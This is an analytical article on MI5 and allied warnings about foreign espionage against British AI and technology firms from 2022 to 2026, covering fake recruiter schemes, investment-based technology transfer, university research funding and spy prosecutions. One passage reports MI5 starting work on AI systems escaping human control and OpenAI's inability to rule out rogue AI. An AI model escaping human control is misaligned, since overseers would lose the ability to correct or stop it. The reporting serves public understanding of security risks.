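# MI5 and NPSA public warnings about state espionage against UK AI companies

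## Who issues the warnings, and what each one said from 2022 to 2026

Since 2022, Britain's security services have repeatedly and publicly warned technology companies that foreign states are trying to take their work. Most of these warnings come from MI5, the UK's domestic security service, and Ken McCallum, its Director General since 2020, usually delivers them. They cover espionage in a broad sense, including hacked networks, stolen files, job offers made under a false identity, and business deals whose real purpose is to acquire know-how. MI5 names China most often, and the Chinese government denies the accusation.

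AI companies are one of several groups of targets. MI5 tends to refer to "emerging technology", an official category that includes AI and fields such as quantum computing and synthetic biology, or more loosely to innovators, start-ups and researchers. A statement about innovators applies to a firm that machines aircraft parts as much as to one that trains language models, so it matters which group McCallum was talking about each time.

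### MI5, the NPSA and the NCSC

MI5 investigates terrorism and what it calls state threats, meaning hostile covert activity by foreign governments, such as espionage, political interference, sabotage and violence. It also has an older, less visible job of helping businesses and other organisations protect themselves against national security threats. Since March 2023, this job has belonged to the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), the part of MI5 that advises on protecting people, premises and information. NPSA's predecessor, the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), answered directly to McCallum.

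The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is a separate organisation within GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. It advises on the security of computers and networks, often in joint guidance with the NPSA, and publishes its own assessments. According to its *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, NCSC analysts combine classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and open sources. The NCSC's writing on AI is often about how attackers will use the technology rather than who wants to steal it. In an interview with Powell in *Securing the age of AI*, an NCSC technical director who gave her name only as Kate cited the centre's judgement that AI tools will "almost certainly" make attackers better at exploiting known weaknesses.

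The public warnings take several forms, and an outsider can check some of them much better than others. The threat update is a speech, usually annual, to an invited audience. MI5 publishes the text, so anyone can see what McCallum claimed and how he hedged it. He sometimes appears with foreign counterparts, which shows that allied services agree with him but adds no evidence. Closed briefings leave little public record beyond what the government announces. An Espionage Alert is far more specific because it names a person or body that MI5 links to a foreign intelligence service. The NPSA's web pages hold standing advice that a start-up can read at any time.

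Business groups also relay the speeches. *MI5 Director General gives latest threat update* (2024), from the technology trade association techUK, summarised that year's speech, and the Hull & Humber Chamber's *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025* (2025) gave local firms the text of the next one.

McCallum gave all the speeches. He mentioned the protective security arm mainly as a source of help. In July 2022, for example, he told listeners to contact its advisers through its website or LinkedIn.

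### Two speeches in 2022

On 6 July 2022 McCallum and Christopher Wray, then Director of the FBI, spoke to business and academic leaders at Thames House, MI5's London headquarters. The heads of the two services had never shared a public platform before. They spoke about the Chinese Communist Party and parts of the Chinese state, which McCallum distinguished from Chinese people and from the many Chinese students in Britain. He also said he did not want the UK to cut itself off from China.

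His main point, in the text that MI5 (2022) published, was that most of what China's ruling party put at risk was "not, so to speak, my stuff". It was the expertise, technology, research and commercial advantage held by his audience. The later warnings to companies rest on this argument. A security service cannot guard every laboratory and start-up as it guards state secrets, so it has to persuade the owners to protect what they hold.

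McCallum mentioned AI twice in his address. The first time, he told anyone involved in cutting-edge technology, AI, advanced research or product development that "the chances are your know-how is of material interest to the CCP". He was describing the party's likely interests and did not say that anyone had stolen anything from a British AI company. The cases he went on to describe came from aerospace, precision engineering, think tanks and academic research, and none involved such a company.

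The second mention concerns investment. The National Security and Investment Act, in force since that January, gave ministers wider powers to examine takeovers and share purchases. McCallum reported a steady flow of cases affecting critical national interests, "whether that's technologies with military applications; advanced materials; or data and AI". Submitting a deal for review does not make an investor a spy, and McCallum did not say how many of the deals concerned AI or which countries the buyers came from. This is still the more concrete of the two statements because it refers to actual cases before the government.

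McCallum quoted MI5 advice from 1990 on how Chinese intelligence officers patiently turn acquaintances into "friends". He said the tactics were still identical, though the internet had changed their scale.

Four months later he gave his threat update, again at Thames House but aimed at the public. MI5's *Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update* (2022) is the full text of the speech and does not mention AI. On China, he referred back to what he had said that summer. He said Chinese information-gathering used businesspeople and researchers as well as intelligence officers and hackers "to steal government and commercial information alike". Most of the new material on China was about intimidating Chinese dissidents abroad and cultivating politicians. The closest the speech comes to AI is a remark on MI5's own data analysis, for which it had formed a partnership with the Alan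 Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI.

### Technologists and universities, 2023 to 2026

The event closest to a warning specifically for AI companies took place in October 2023, when the heads of the five domestic security services in the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, appeared together at Stanford University in Silicon Valley. MI5 announced the event under the headline "Five Eyes launch drive to secure innovation", and the five services published advice for technology firms there. McCallum said that attempts by other states to steal competitive advantage were rising sharply in all five countries. He said the states that led in AI, quantum computing and synthetic biology would have the power to shape everyone's future.

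AI comes first in this list, and the reason for protecting it is strategic as well as commercial. But the claim about theft covers emerging technology as a whole. McCallum's figure at the time for how many people in Britain Chinese agents had approached online also did not count AI workers separately.

University heads heard the same message in two closed briefings. In April 2024 McCallum and the NCSC's then interim head, Felicity Oswald, spoke to the vice-chancellors of leading research universities about foreign states' interest in their work. Another briefing followed in February 2026. Many AI companies begin in university departments and hire from them, so their founders have some reason to take notice. The briefings are evidence about universities, though, and companies face different routes of attack and need different defences. Academics publish most of what they find and routinely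 work with foreign colleagues, while a company can keep its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) on its own servers and choose who has access.

### The threat updates of 2024, 2025 and 2026

McCallum gave the October 2024 update at the Counter Terrorism Operations Centre in west London. Even techUK, a technology trade body, began its summary with terrorism. The Jersey Evening Post's *MI5 ‘alive’ to risk Middle East tensions pose to terror threat* led with Russia's wish to cause "mayhem" on British streets and Iranian-backed plots against people in the UK.

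A year later, on 16 October 2025, McCallum spoke at Thames House again. Reuters' *UK facing growing threat from Russia, Iran, and terrorists, MI5 chief says* (2025) listed China with Russia and Iran among the hostile states. McCallum also named covert technology transfer as one of the Chinese activities that MI5 works to stop. The speech drew attention for a passage on AI unlike anything in the two 2022 speeches. According to The Independent's *MI5 looking at potential risk from out-of-control AI* (2025), McCallum said that British intelligence had begun work on the risk from AI systems that escape human control. This risk need not involve a foreign state. He said he was not "forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios", but thought it would be "reckless" to ignore the harm AI might do.

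By 13 October 2026, AI had become one of the main subjects of the update. In CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026), McCallum says AI was "already supercharging" some threats, above all in cyber security. He worried that "comparatively low sophistication actors" would gain abilities they now lack if governments failed to set effective limits. Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) adds that MI5 had caught would-be attackers using AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods. It also reports that McCallum's greatest concern about misuse was terrorists developing biological weapons, a danger that, according to CNN, he said had not yet been realised.

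On China, CNN mentions an alert that MI5 had sent to the academic community a fortnight earlier and the first convictions in Britain for national security offences connected to Beijing, but no warning about theft from AI firms. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats* doesn't mention one either. Both omissions are weak evidence about the speech, because a short news story leaves out most of what a speaker says and the Council's piece is mainly about extremism. Only the full text, which MI5 published on its website, can settle whether McCallum raised the subject.

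### Did the warning about AI change?

These speeches suggest a change in thinking about AI. Those from 2022 and 2023 presented it mainly as something states wanted to steal, while those from 2025 and 2026 presented it mainly as a tool for attackers and a risk in itself.

The difference is real, but part of it comes from comparing speeches to different audiences. The earlier examples come from the joint address of July 2022 and from Stanford, where McCallum was speaking to people who own or invest in technology. He told them what they stood to lose, so he discussed AI as property. The later examples come from threat updates, in which he tells the public what might hurt them. The proper comparison for those is the November 2022 update, in which McCallum did not mention AI. AI was prominent in the October 2026 update, but the new material did not replace a passage about stolen AI, since the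 2022 update had none.

MI5 probably added a second worry about AI rather than giving up its earlier concern about theft. The 2025 speech still listed technology transfer, and in 2026 MI5 briefed university heads in February and sent its alert to academics in September. Even so, a company that followed only the press coverage of the last two threat updates would learn a good deal about rogue systems and AI-assisted attacks, but could easily miss that MI5 regards the company's own models as worth stealing.

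In the October 2026 speech, McCallum announced a new institution to address the second worry, the AI Threat Assessment Centre (AITAC). According to *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (Khanna, 2026), it sits inside MI5 and brings together expertise from a range of bodies. It produces "all-source" assessments, which combine secret intelligence with open information. McCallum wants these assessments to "separate the bluster from the realities". As a reason to trust the judgement behind them, he cited his thirty years of weighing reports of threats and said, "I'm not easy to alarm, and neither is my organisation". Khanna also reports that the intelligence agencies are working with the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, to keep ahead of people who would misuse them.

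The centre's job is described as assessing dangers that come from AI, while the NPSA and NCSC already have the task of protecting AI companies from spies. The two tasks could overlap, since whoever steals a model may also misuse it, but the published descriptions of the centre do not make that connection. *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (Constantin, 2026) discusses the opening alongside evidence that OpenAI gave to MPs in the same week, when the company said it could not assure them about rogue AI. That comparison, which is Constantin's and not McCallum's, presents AI developers as a possible source of danger, whereas MI5 had addressed them as potential victims in July 2022.

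### Russia and Iran

MI5 regularly names Russia and Iran alongside China, but it does not accuse all three equally of seeking British technology. In his July 2022 address, McCallum mentioned Russian and Iranian covert activity as a continuing part of MI5's workload, but every account he gave of technology acquisition concerned China.

The November 2022 update lists espionage and cyber attacks in Russia's "covert toolkit", along with assassination attempts, disinformation and election interference. McCallum's example of Russian information theft was military, and he spoke of protecting British military secrets from Russian hackers. On Iran, MI5 recorded ambitions to kidnap or kill people in Britain whom the regime regards as enemies. McCallum compared Russia, Iran and China using a football analogy, which he admitted was imperfect. In his version, Russia throws elbows, Iran is violent towards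 anyone who supports another team, and the Chinese authorities are trying "to buy the league" and hire away the coaches.

By 2026 MI5 was emphasising physical attack even more. Reuters reported that McCallum called Russia "aggressor number one" and said that the expulsion of its officials from embassies had left it dependent on criminals and volunteers. Such people can be paid to start a fire, but they are poorly suited to slowly cultivating an engineer as a source. McCallum also accused Iran of plotting against Jewish communities and taking a growing interest in military sites. Russia and Iran both reject the accusations. The closest example to a technology company is a drone factory in Swindon, which a man has been charged with preparing to sabotage, CNN reported. When MI5 tells British companies that a state wants to acquire their technology, it nearly always means China.

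## How states are said to obtain technology, and the cases given

In July 2022 McCallum listed six ways MI5 saw the Chinese Communist Party exploiting British expertise: covert theft, technology transfer, using academic research, gathering privileged information, cultivating contacts online, and hacking. Some of these are crimes, but others can be legal, and McCallum acknowledged in MI5's published text that "clandestine espionage methodology isn't always necessary". Most of the technology cases in later warnings fit at least one of these categories.

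A few of the cases include names and dates, or a court's verdict. More often, McCallum gave a sentence or two about an unnamed person or company, and his audience had to rely on MI5's account.

### Fake recruiters and fake jobs

MI5 calls the first contact by a suspected foreign agent an "approach". It usually comes through a networking site, under a false identity. An approach does not mean that the agent obtained anything.

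McCallum gave the fullest British example in 2022. Somebody contacted a British aviation expert online, took him through what looked like an ordinary recruitment process and offered him an attractive job. He travelled to China twice, where his hosts wined and dined him. Then they asked him for detailed technical information on military aircraft, and paid him. Chinese intelligence officers were running the "company" that had offered him the job. McCallum said MI5 stepped in at this point, but did not say what the man had already handed over or whether he had worked out who his employers were.

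The target has already accepted hospitality and perhaps money when the improper request arrives, which makes it awkward to refuse. The MI5 advice from 1990 that McCallum read out calls this "a debt of obligation". McCallum also cited a similar case abroad, in which an Estonian court convicted a NATO maritime scientist of passing information to Chinese handlers who had claimed to work for a think tank.

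In October 2025 McCallum said that Chinese spies were creating fake job adverts to lure British professionals into handing over information, according to AsiaOne's *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* (2026). Adverts save spies some work, because applicants come forward themselves and send CVs that show what they have had access to. The term "professionals" includes machine-learning engineers, but McCallum did not single them out.

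A month later MI5 sent an Espionage Alert to Parliament. The alert named two online profiles of headhunters who MI5 believed were working for Chinese intelligence officers on sites like LinkedIn. According to the UK government's *Action to disrupt and deter threats to UK*, they sought people with access to sensitive information about the British state. City AM's *China threat policy questioned amid urgent MI5 warnings* adds that offers in the wider campaign included paid trips to China and cryptocurrency in return for information. The alert went to MPs, peers and parliamentary staff, so it is evidence of the method but provides little evidence about technology firms.

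The most detailed public account of the method is a bulletin that the Five Eyes domestic security services published together on 3 June 2026. ABC News' *Five Eyes alliance warns that China is targeting personnel* (2026) sets out the stages:

1. A Chinese military intelligence officer, or an associate, poses as a consultant or recruiter and advertises for a foreign policy or defence analyst on a site such as LinkedIn, Indeed or Upwork.
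2. The officers search the applicants' CVs for people who might have useful access, and interview them online.
3. They commission a report on a subject such as defence, trade or China's relations with other countries. Each report earns the writer between a few hundred and several thousand dollars, through PayPal, Western Union or cryptocurrency.
4. They press for more sensitive information and move the conversation to an encrypted messaging service.

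Recruiting through online job adverts is easy to repeat because nobody has to travel or meet, unlike in the aviation expert's case. The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders* reports thousands of these adverts. MI5's *Five Eyes Joint Bulletin* (2026) describes the employers as fake "cover companies" located outside China, which makes them harder to recognise as Chinese.

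In the Five Eyes' *Safeguarding Our Secrets*, the five services were mainly concerned with government and military staff, along with "anyone with access to classified or privileged information". They also considered journalists and think tank employees with only indirect access to government to be at risk. According to the bulletin, as quoted in KTVZ's *Chinese spies using online job platforms to recruit* (2026), the spies ultimately want "privileged military, political and economic intelligence". An AI researcher who takes paid consulting work could be deceived in the same way, and a first report on, say, trends in British chip design would seem harmless. This is an inference from how the method works, as the services' own examples were analysts of foreign policy and defence.

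China's embassy in London called the June warning "entirely fabricated" and "malicious slander", AsiaOne reported.

### Deals, investments and hidden owners

McCallum's example of technology transfer was Smith's Harlow, a British precision engineering firm. In 2017 it agreed to make three technology transfers to a Chinese company, Futures Aerospace. Futures paid £3 million for the first, which covered quality control procedures and training courses. After Smith's Harlow shared more of its valuable intellectual property, Futures abandoned the deal. Smith's Harlow went into administration in 2020. Its chairman said the buyers had taken what they wanted and "didn't need the shell of Smith's".

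This is one of the few cases in the warnings that name a British company. It shows the danger of a staged deal, in which the seller hands over its know-how a piece at a time and the buyer can leave once it has learned enough. It is weaker evidence of state espionage, because Smith's Harlow agreed to the transfers. McCallum presented the case as an example of the Chinese Communist Party extracting British advantage, but he offered nothing to show that the Chinese state directed Futures. The evidence would look much the same if Futures were a private buyer that lost interest halfway. McCallum also did not say how far the failed deal caused the collapse of Smith's Harlow.

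The NPSA makes a similar argument to investors, using an older example from railways. In 2004 China invited bids to build 200 high-speed trains, on condition that foreign manufacturers worked with a domestic partner and handed over key technologies. The NPSA writes that within three years Chinese firms had "allegedly" started producing trains based on the foreign designs, in breach of licences that limited the technology to the Chinese market. The Chinese firms now compete abroad with the companies that supplied the technology. The manufacturers knew they had to hand over technology to enter the market, and the dispute is over what the Chinese firms did afterwards.

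Neither example involves AI. A similar deal with an AI company could cause harm faster, because a partner with access to the code and model weights can copy them in hours, whereas Smith's Harlow had to pass on part of its knowledge through training courses.

The cases McCallum described at Stanford in October 2023 involved more concealment, and he gave less detail about them. Over the previous year, MI5 had seen Chinese companies try to gain access to sensitive British technology through investments and other routes that hid China's full role, often behind complicated company structures. According to the BBC's *MI5 head warns of 'epic scale' of Chinese espionage*, at least two of the companies wanted to avoid legally required scrutiny, presumably under the National Security and Investment Act. MI5 and its allies also disrupted the acquisition of a sensitive British technology company linked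 to UK military supply chains and to the supply chains of other large Western firms.

If the account is right, these cases are better evidence of bad faith than Smith's Harlow, because an honest investor has little reason to hide from a legal review. But the account leaves out the companies' names and what they made, so the target of the blocked acquisition might have been an AI company or a maker of radar parts. McCallum mentioned AI in the same interview when he explained how the theft of advanced research could harm Western countries, but he did not connect it to any of the cases. The BBC noted that China has consistently denied accusations of espionage and wrongdoing.

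### University research

Universities appear more often than companies in the public cases, and their dependence on outside money gives foreign states another way to gain access. *China spy case shows the UK must do more* (2025), from the think tank Chatham House, argues that Chinese intelligence operatives see both commerce and education as "soft targets" in their search for technology, economic leverage and influence.

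In 2022 McCallum's evidence on research was that more than 50 students linked to China's People's Liberation Army had left Britain after the government tightened the Academic Technology Approval Scheme, which vets foreign researchers in sensitive subjects. Such a link is a reason for concern about what a student learns, but it does not prove theft, and McCallum did not accuse those who left of stealing anything.

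His claims in October 2023 were more serious. The BBC reported that MI5 believed that a Chinese company had acquired stolen research data from a top British university and that others had tried to get around management and regulatory controls at two more leading institutions to reach and influence advanced research. The BBC did not identify the universities or the field of the stolen data. Ministers also spoke in general terms the following spring. Ward (2024) reported the government's warning that foreign states were using universities to "steal advantage" by covertly acquiring British intellectual property.

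MI5 was far more specific on 30 September 2026, when it published an Espionage Alert on the China General Technology Research Institute (CGTRI), also known as the China Academy of General Technology. This was the first alert MI5 had independently made public. The institute is part of a state-owned conglomerate, according to Times Higher Education's *MI5 issues China espionage warning to UK universities* (2026). MI5 claimed that the institute has "very strong ties" to the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's civilian intelligence service, and that its main purpose is to fund academic research that makes the MSS better at spying.

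Muncaster (2026), in *MI5 Warns Over 100 Academics Helped China's Espionage Plans*, quotes the central finding that more than 100 "UK-linked academics" had contributed to projects that the MSS funded through the institute. The subjects included AI, cybersecurity, covert communications systems and steganography (hiding messages inside ordinary files such as pictures). The total covers all these subjects, so it is unclear how many of the academics worked on AI.

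The institute's money seems to have reached British academics indirectly, through projects it funded at Chinese universities, whose researchers then brought in British colleagues. MI5 accepted that many institutions and individuals had dealt with the institute in good faith because its links to the MSS were obscure, and that in some cases academics might not have known it was funding the work. Britain has no national database of international research collaborations, and Wonkhe's *Espionage alert sees MI5 take an interest in Chinese research collaboration* (2026) points out that even with one, the ultimate source of an overseas partner's funding would be very difficult to trace.

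Press accounts of the alert went further than its wording, in opposite directions. Times Higher Education wrote that the 100 or more academics had contributed "unknowingly", which clears all of them, whereas MI5 described only some as unaware. The Guardian's report, which appears in China Money Network's *MI5 Issues Spy Alert to UK Universities Over Chinese Front Company* (2026), treats the affair as theft of research. It states that MI5 believes it has clear evidence of sensitive information passing back to Chinese intelligence, and that some British-based academics received Chinese honours as well as money. The passages of the alert that MI5's critics and supporters have quoted describe a spy service paying for research it can use. That may harm British security as much as theft would, but a funder that receives the results it paid for has not stolen them in the ordinary sense.

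The alert also has legal consequences, which is probably one reason MI5 published it. It cites two offences in the National Security Act 2023. Section 17 covers obtaining a material benefit from a foreign intelligence service, which could matter to anyone who accepts a grant. Section 3 covers assisting such a service. *‘Imaginary and purely fabricated’* (Stan, 2026) explains that a person commits this second offence by acting in a way likely to give the service material help, if they know this or ought reasonably to know it. Before the alert, an academic could plausibly say that nobody outside the intelligence world knew what the institute was. Wonkhe argues that anyone doing research with its support now ought to know.

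That reasoning works for academics who know that the institute funds them. It applies less clearly to those who have dealt only with a Chinese university, because they may now know that the institute serves the MSS but not that it funds their project. Whether they "ought" to have found out depends on how much checking a court would expect of them. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, wrote to vice-chancellors asking them to make sure that staff ended all arrangements with the institute.

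China's embassy dismissed the allegations as "imaginary and purely fabricated". It formally protested and urged the British intelligence authorities to stop undermining research cooperation between the two countries. In AsiaOne's account, the embassy did not respond to specific points, such as who controls the institute or what it funds.

This is the public case closest to British AI work, because MI5 named both the foreign body and the subject, though it concerns academics rather than companies. The reason given for China's interest in AI is also different. At Stanford, McCallum's concern for technology firms was competitive advantage, while the research in the alert was meant to improve the MSS's own espionage. An AI start-up whose founder keeps a university post could be targeted for both reasons.

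### Cyber intrusion

In his 2022 speech, McCallum left most of the subject of hacking to the FBI's Christopher Wray. McCallum did describe attacks on a wide range of government and commercial targets by three "Advanced Persistent Threat" groups, a label for well-resourced hackers who stay inside a network for a long time. The British government has attributed all three groups to China's Ministry of State Security (MSS). He also said the UK had disrupted a sophisticated threat to critical aerospace companies in May 2022. He did not name any AI company as a victim.

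### What the courts have decided

The strongest evidence of technology theft in McCallum's 2022 address is the case of Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer. In late 2021 a US court convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets from the American aviation industry. McCallum said that Xu had also worked in Europe, as part of an MSS network that targeted aerospace, and that MI5 helped the British targets reduce the risk until the FBI's case dealt with the problem. The conviction supports the American part of this account, but the public has only McCallum's word for the British part.

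The first British convictions for spying for China appear to date from May 2026, more than two years after McCallum spoke at Stanford in October 2023. In 2024 prosecutors charged Christopher Cash, a parliamentary researcher, and Christopher Berry, an academic, under the Official Secrets Act with giving China information that could harm the UK's safety or interests. They dropped the charges in September 2025, shortly before the trial was due to start.

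According to PBS's *UK's MI5 chief calls China a security threat* (2025), the Director of Public Prosecutions, Stephen Parkinson, blamed the collapse of the case against Cash and Berry on officials' refusal to testify that China had been a threat to national security at the time of the alleged offences, between 2021 and 2023. The prime minister, Keir Starmer, denied interfering, and the government published witness statements in which its deputy national security adviser called China the biggest state threat to Britain's economic security. McCallum said he was frustrated when opportunities to prosecute came to nothing. Cash and Berry deny wrongdoing, and the Chinese embassy called the allegations "pure fabrication and malicious slander". The accusation remains untested, and nobody had accused the two men of taking technology.

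The old Act covered spying for countries that Britain regarded as enemies, so the dispute over China's status mattered. Section 3 of the newer law depends on whether someone helped a foreign intelligence service. Prosecutors used that offence in the next case, against Chi Leung "Peter" Wai, a Border Force officer, and Chung Biu "Bill" Yuen, a retired Hong Kong police superintendent. A jury convicted both in May 2026. AsiaOne's *2 men jailed in Britain for spying for China* (2026) describes them as believed to be the first people convicted of spying for China in Britain. McCallum must have meant this case when he spoke that October of the "first ever convictions for national security offences" connected to Beijing.

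Wai and Yuen spied on Hong Kong pro-democracy campaigners in Britain rather than on laboratories. They did so between December 2023 and May 2024 for the Hong Kong authorities and ultimately China. ABC News' *UK border official and former Hong Kong cop jailed for spying* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, their targets included the former Hong Kong lawmaker Nathan Law and British politicians critical of China. The jury also convicted Wai of misconduct in public office for searching a government database for details about people of interest to Hong Kong. On 18 June the judge sentenced Wai to ten years in prison and Yuen to eight. Both had denied the charges, and the embassy called the prosecution "nothing but a political move of abusing the law".

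None of the cases described here, whether or not it went to court, is an identified theft from a British AI company. This is limited evidence that these companies are safe, because MI5 often ends a case by disrupting the activity, as it did with the aviation expert and the blocked acquisition, and there may then be no public trial. A company that has lost its models to a foreign state also has good commercial reasons not to disclose it.

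## What the published figures count

Because so few cases are public, the figures McCallum gives matter more. Some count people whom suspected spies contacted online. Others estimate how many companies are exposed, or describe how busy MI5 is. Trade publications have conflated some of these figures, and a government press release appears to have muddled one.

### Ten thousand people, then twenty thousand

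MI5 publicised a total of 10,000 in April 2021, at the start of a campaign to teach government workers about fake profiles (BBC, *MI5 warns of spies using LinkedIn to trick staff into spilling secrets*). McCallum used the figure again that July in MI5's *Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update 2021*. Ministers repeated it in May 2022 when they launched an app for checking suspicious contacts (UK government, *New app to counter malicious approaches online*). The total of 20,000 comes from an interview McCallum gave the BBC at Stanford in October 2023.

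| Date | Total | What it counts | Period | Whose spies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | At least 10,000 | UK nationals approached | Past five years | Hostile states, unnamed | BBC |
| July 2021 | Over 10,000 | Disguised approaches | Not given | "Foreign spies" | MI5 |
| May 2022 | Over 10,000 | UK nationals targeted | "The last year" | No state named | UK government |
| October 2023 | Over 20,000 | People in the UK approached | Not given | Suspected Chinese agents | BBC |

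The 2023 total was double the 2021 total, as the BBC reported, but this doesn't show that Chinese approaches doubled, because the 2021 total covered hostile states in general. If China had been behind 8,000 of the first 10,000, for example, Chinese approaches would have grown to two and a half times their earlier number. Neither of the 2021 statements separates out China, so outsiders can't calculate the actual increase. National Technology News' *20,000 Brits approached online by Chinese spies, says MI5* omitted the distinction and reported that Chinese agents had contacted twice as many people as in 2021.

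Other differences could push the comparison the opposite way. "People in the UK" is a wider group than "UK nationals" because it includes foreign researchers and engineers working in Britain, and AI laboratories employ many of them. In his July 2021 speech, McCallum counted approaches rather than people, so a recruiter who wrote to the same engineer three times under three names would add three to the count.

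The period each total covers matters most when calculating a yearly rate. Two and a half years passed between April 2021 and October 2023. If both totals counted the same thing from the same starting date, the extra 10,000 people would mean the rate had doubled, from 2,000 a year over the previous five years to 4,000 a year.

But the government's release of May 2022 dated the 10,000 to "the last year", and the BBC's *New app to help spot online spies* repeated this, adding that officials said approaches had increased significantly. On that reading, the rate in 2022 was already 10,000 a year. Another 10,000 over the 17 months to October 2023 would be about 7,000 a year, a fall of nearly a third. Whether the figures show a doubling or a decline therefore depends on the phrase "the last year" in the government's release.

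Most likely, someone in government put the wrong period on an old number. McCallum's quotation in the release gives no period and repeats his sentence of July 2021 almost word for word. If the release was right, and MI5 had found another 10,000 people in one year on top of the 10,000 in the previous five, the total for all states would have been near 20,000 by spring 2022. McCallum would then have had little reason to present 20,000 as news 17 months later, unless he was counting China alone.

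The totals also include only the approaches that MI5 noticed, so the true number of approaches by spies could be far above 20,000. According to the government's release, LinkedIn blocked 11.6 million fake accounts at registration in the first half of 2021, and three quarters of the 1,000 British professionals in a University of Portsmouth survey said they had knowingly received requests from suspicious profiles. MI5 has not explained how it tells a spy's profile from a fraudster's. Some of the growth since 2021 may also come from better detection, because from May 2022 users of the new app could report profiles to the authorities.

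The BBC reported in 2021 that many of the people approached were thought to have engaged with the profiles at first. MI5 did not say how many went on to a meeting or handed anything over, and it did not break the total down by occupation. The 2021 figure included staff in virtually every government department as well as people in key industries, so the share working in AI could be tiny or substantial.

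McCallum does not seem to have updated the 20,000 figure, which is now more than three years old. The full text of his October 2025 speech, which the Hull & Humber Chamber reproduced, gives no count of approaches, nor does CNN's account of the October 2026 speech. The Five Eyes services reported thousands of fake job adverts in June 2026, but a count of adverts isn't comparable to a count of approaches, because one advert can draw many applicants or none.

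### Companies at risk

In coverage of the October 2023 interview, the BBC reported that MI5 was trying to warn "tens of thousands" of British companies potentially at risk, while the Guardian reported 10,000. The two figures may be compatible, because the count depends on how sensitive a firm's work must be for it to be included. NPSA's announcement of the Stanford event, *Five Eyes launches the Five Principles of Secure Innovation*, contains no figures.

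Both numbers are estimates of exposure. A start-up is counted because it owns something a foreign state might want, even if no spy has ever contacted it. The estimates can help in deciding which companies to warn, but they don't measure how many have been targeted. They would also grow as people founded more AI companies, whether or not China's behaviour changed.

Some of the trade press confused the companies at risk with the individuals who had been approached. McCallum's figure of 20,000 counted individuals, many of whom may have worked for the government or a university. *Over 20,000 UK businesses at risk of Chinese espionage, warns MI5 chief* (Nunwick, 2023) combines that figure with his warning to companies. Its first sentence says Chinese spies approached over 20,000 "people and businesses", and Mining Technology carried the same text. A reader could easily conclude that Chinese intelligence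 had targeted 20,000 British firms.

### Hidden access to technology

The figure that comes closest to counting actual attempts to obtain technology is much smaller. McCallum told the BBC that MI5 had counted more than 20 instances in the previous year. In each, a Chinese company was "considering or actively trying" to reach sensitive technology belonging to British companies and universities while hiding China's full role.

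"Considering" would include plans that were never carried out, such as a Chinese company discussing buying into a British start-up through a shell company and then dropping the idea. MI5 might learn of such a plan from an informant, or from a seller the buyer had approached, and would have good reason to record it. But the start-up would have lost nothing and might never have heard of the plan. McCallum did not say how many of the 20 went beyond consideration, or how many succeeded.

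An instance is not necessarily a separate company either, since one buyer could try several targets. McCallum went on to mention about half a dozen cases, so even if they all belong to the total, most of the instances have no public description. MI5 gave no figure for the year before and seems to have given none since, so the figure can't show a trend. It is still better defined than the figure of 20,000 offers, with a stated period, a named country and a fairly clear subject, and it is more relevant to a founder weighing up an unfamiliar investor.

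McCallum was more guarded in his prepared statement at Stanford than in the interview. The Record's *Five Eyes intelligence chiefs warn of ‘sharp rise’ in commercial espionage* (2023) noted that he did not identify the states responsible for the rise. It also quoted Beijing's usual response to British accusations, that China's technical progress "has not been achieved by stealing or robbing others".

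### MI5's caseload

McCallum's other figures describe MI5's own work. In each case the published accounts give a ratio or a percentage without the totals behind it.

| Speech | Change | What it counts | Period | States covered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Seven times as many | Investigations | Since 2018 | China | MI5 |
| October 2024 | Up 48% | Investigations | One year | All state threats | techUK |
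| October 2025 | Up 35% | Individuals under investigation | One year | All state threats | Hull & Humber Chamber |
| October 2026 | Four times as large | "Caseload", not defined | Ten years | All state threats | CNN |

The two yearly rises can't be combined, because the first is a rise in investigations and the second is a rise in the number of people investigated. Multiplying 1.48 by 1.35 gives 1.998, but this doesn't show that the work doubled between 2023 and 2025. For example, if MI5 had 100 investigations in 2023 and 148 in 2024, with two suspects in each, it would have been investigating 296 people in 2024. A 35% rise would bring that to about 400 people in 2025. If the average investigation then involved 2.7 suspects, there would still be only 148 investigations.

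Larger groups of suspects are quite plausible because Russia had begun hiring teams of amateurs. In his 2025 speech, McCallum mentioned six Bulgarians convicted that May of working for Russia in Britain and across Europe. If MI5 treated them as a single investigation, they would add one to the 2024 measure and six to the 2025 measure.

The 2026 figure, a fourfold rise over ten years, works out to an average of about 15% a year. That is well below either of the two yearly rises, so if all three figures measure roughly the same thing, growth must have been uneven. CNN's report does not define "caseload", which could mean investigations, suspects or even leads.

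The sevenfold rise in China investigations is the figure most relevant to technology companies, though it also covers political interference and the harassment of dissidents. In the same passage of the July 2022 speech, McCallum said MI5 had "already more than doubled our previously-constrained effort" against Chinese activity and planned to grow as much again. "Previously-constrained" means that the number of investigations in 2018 was low at least partly because MI5 had few people to spare, so it is a poor measure of how much China was doing at the time.

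The number of investigations grew sevenfold while effort more than doubled, and that difference is also hard to interpret. If effort had exactly doubled over the same four years, the average investigation would have received less than a third of the effort it did in 2018. MI5 may have become more efficient, opened many smaller inquiries or changed what it calls an investigation, but McCallum did not say which.

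MI5 has also moved people from counter-terrorism to work on state threats. In The Guardian's *MI5 forced to ‘pare back’ counter-terrorism work due to rogue states* (2024), McCallum describes "uncomfortable choices" about how far to cut the capacity MI5 devotes to terrorism to prepare for hostile states. Speaking about terrorism in 2021, he explained that each time MI5 takes up one lead, it leaves others alone. When MI5 assigns more officers to state threats, they will find and open more cases, even if foreign states' activity stays the same.

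The growth may still be real. McCallum explained the move by saying that states had become much more aggressive, and a service short of staff would be unlikely to abandon terrorism work for no reason. The caseload could even understate the threat, since MI5 doesn't have the staff to investigate everything it hears about. Caseload is good evidence of what MI5 considers urgent, but weaker evidence of how fast espionage is growing, especially against a single industry.

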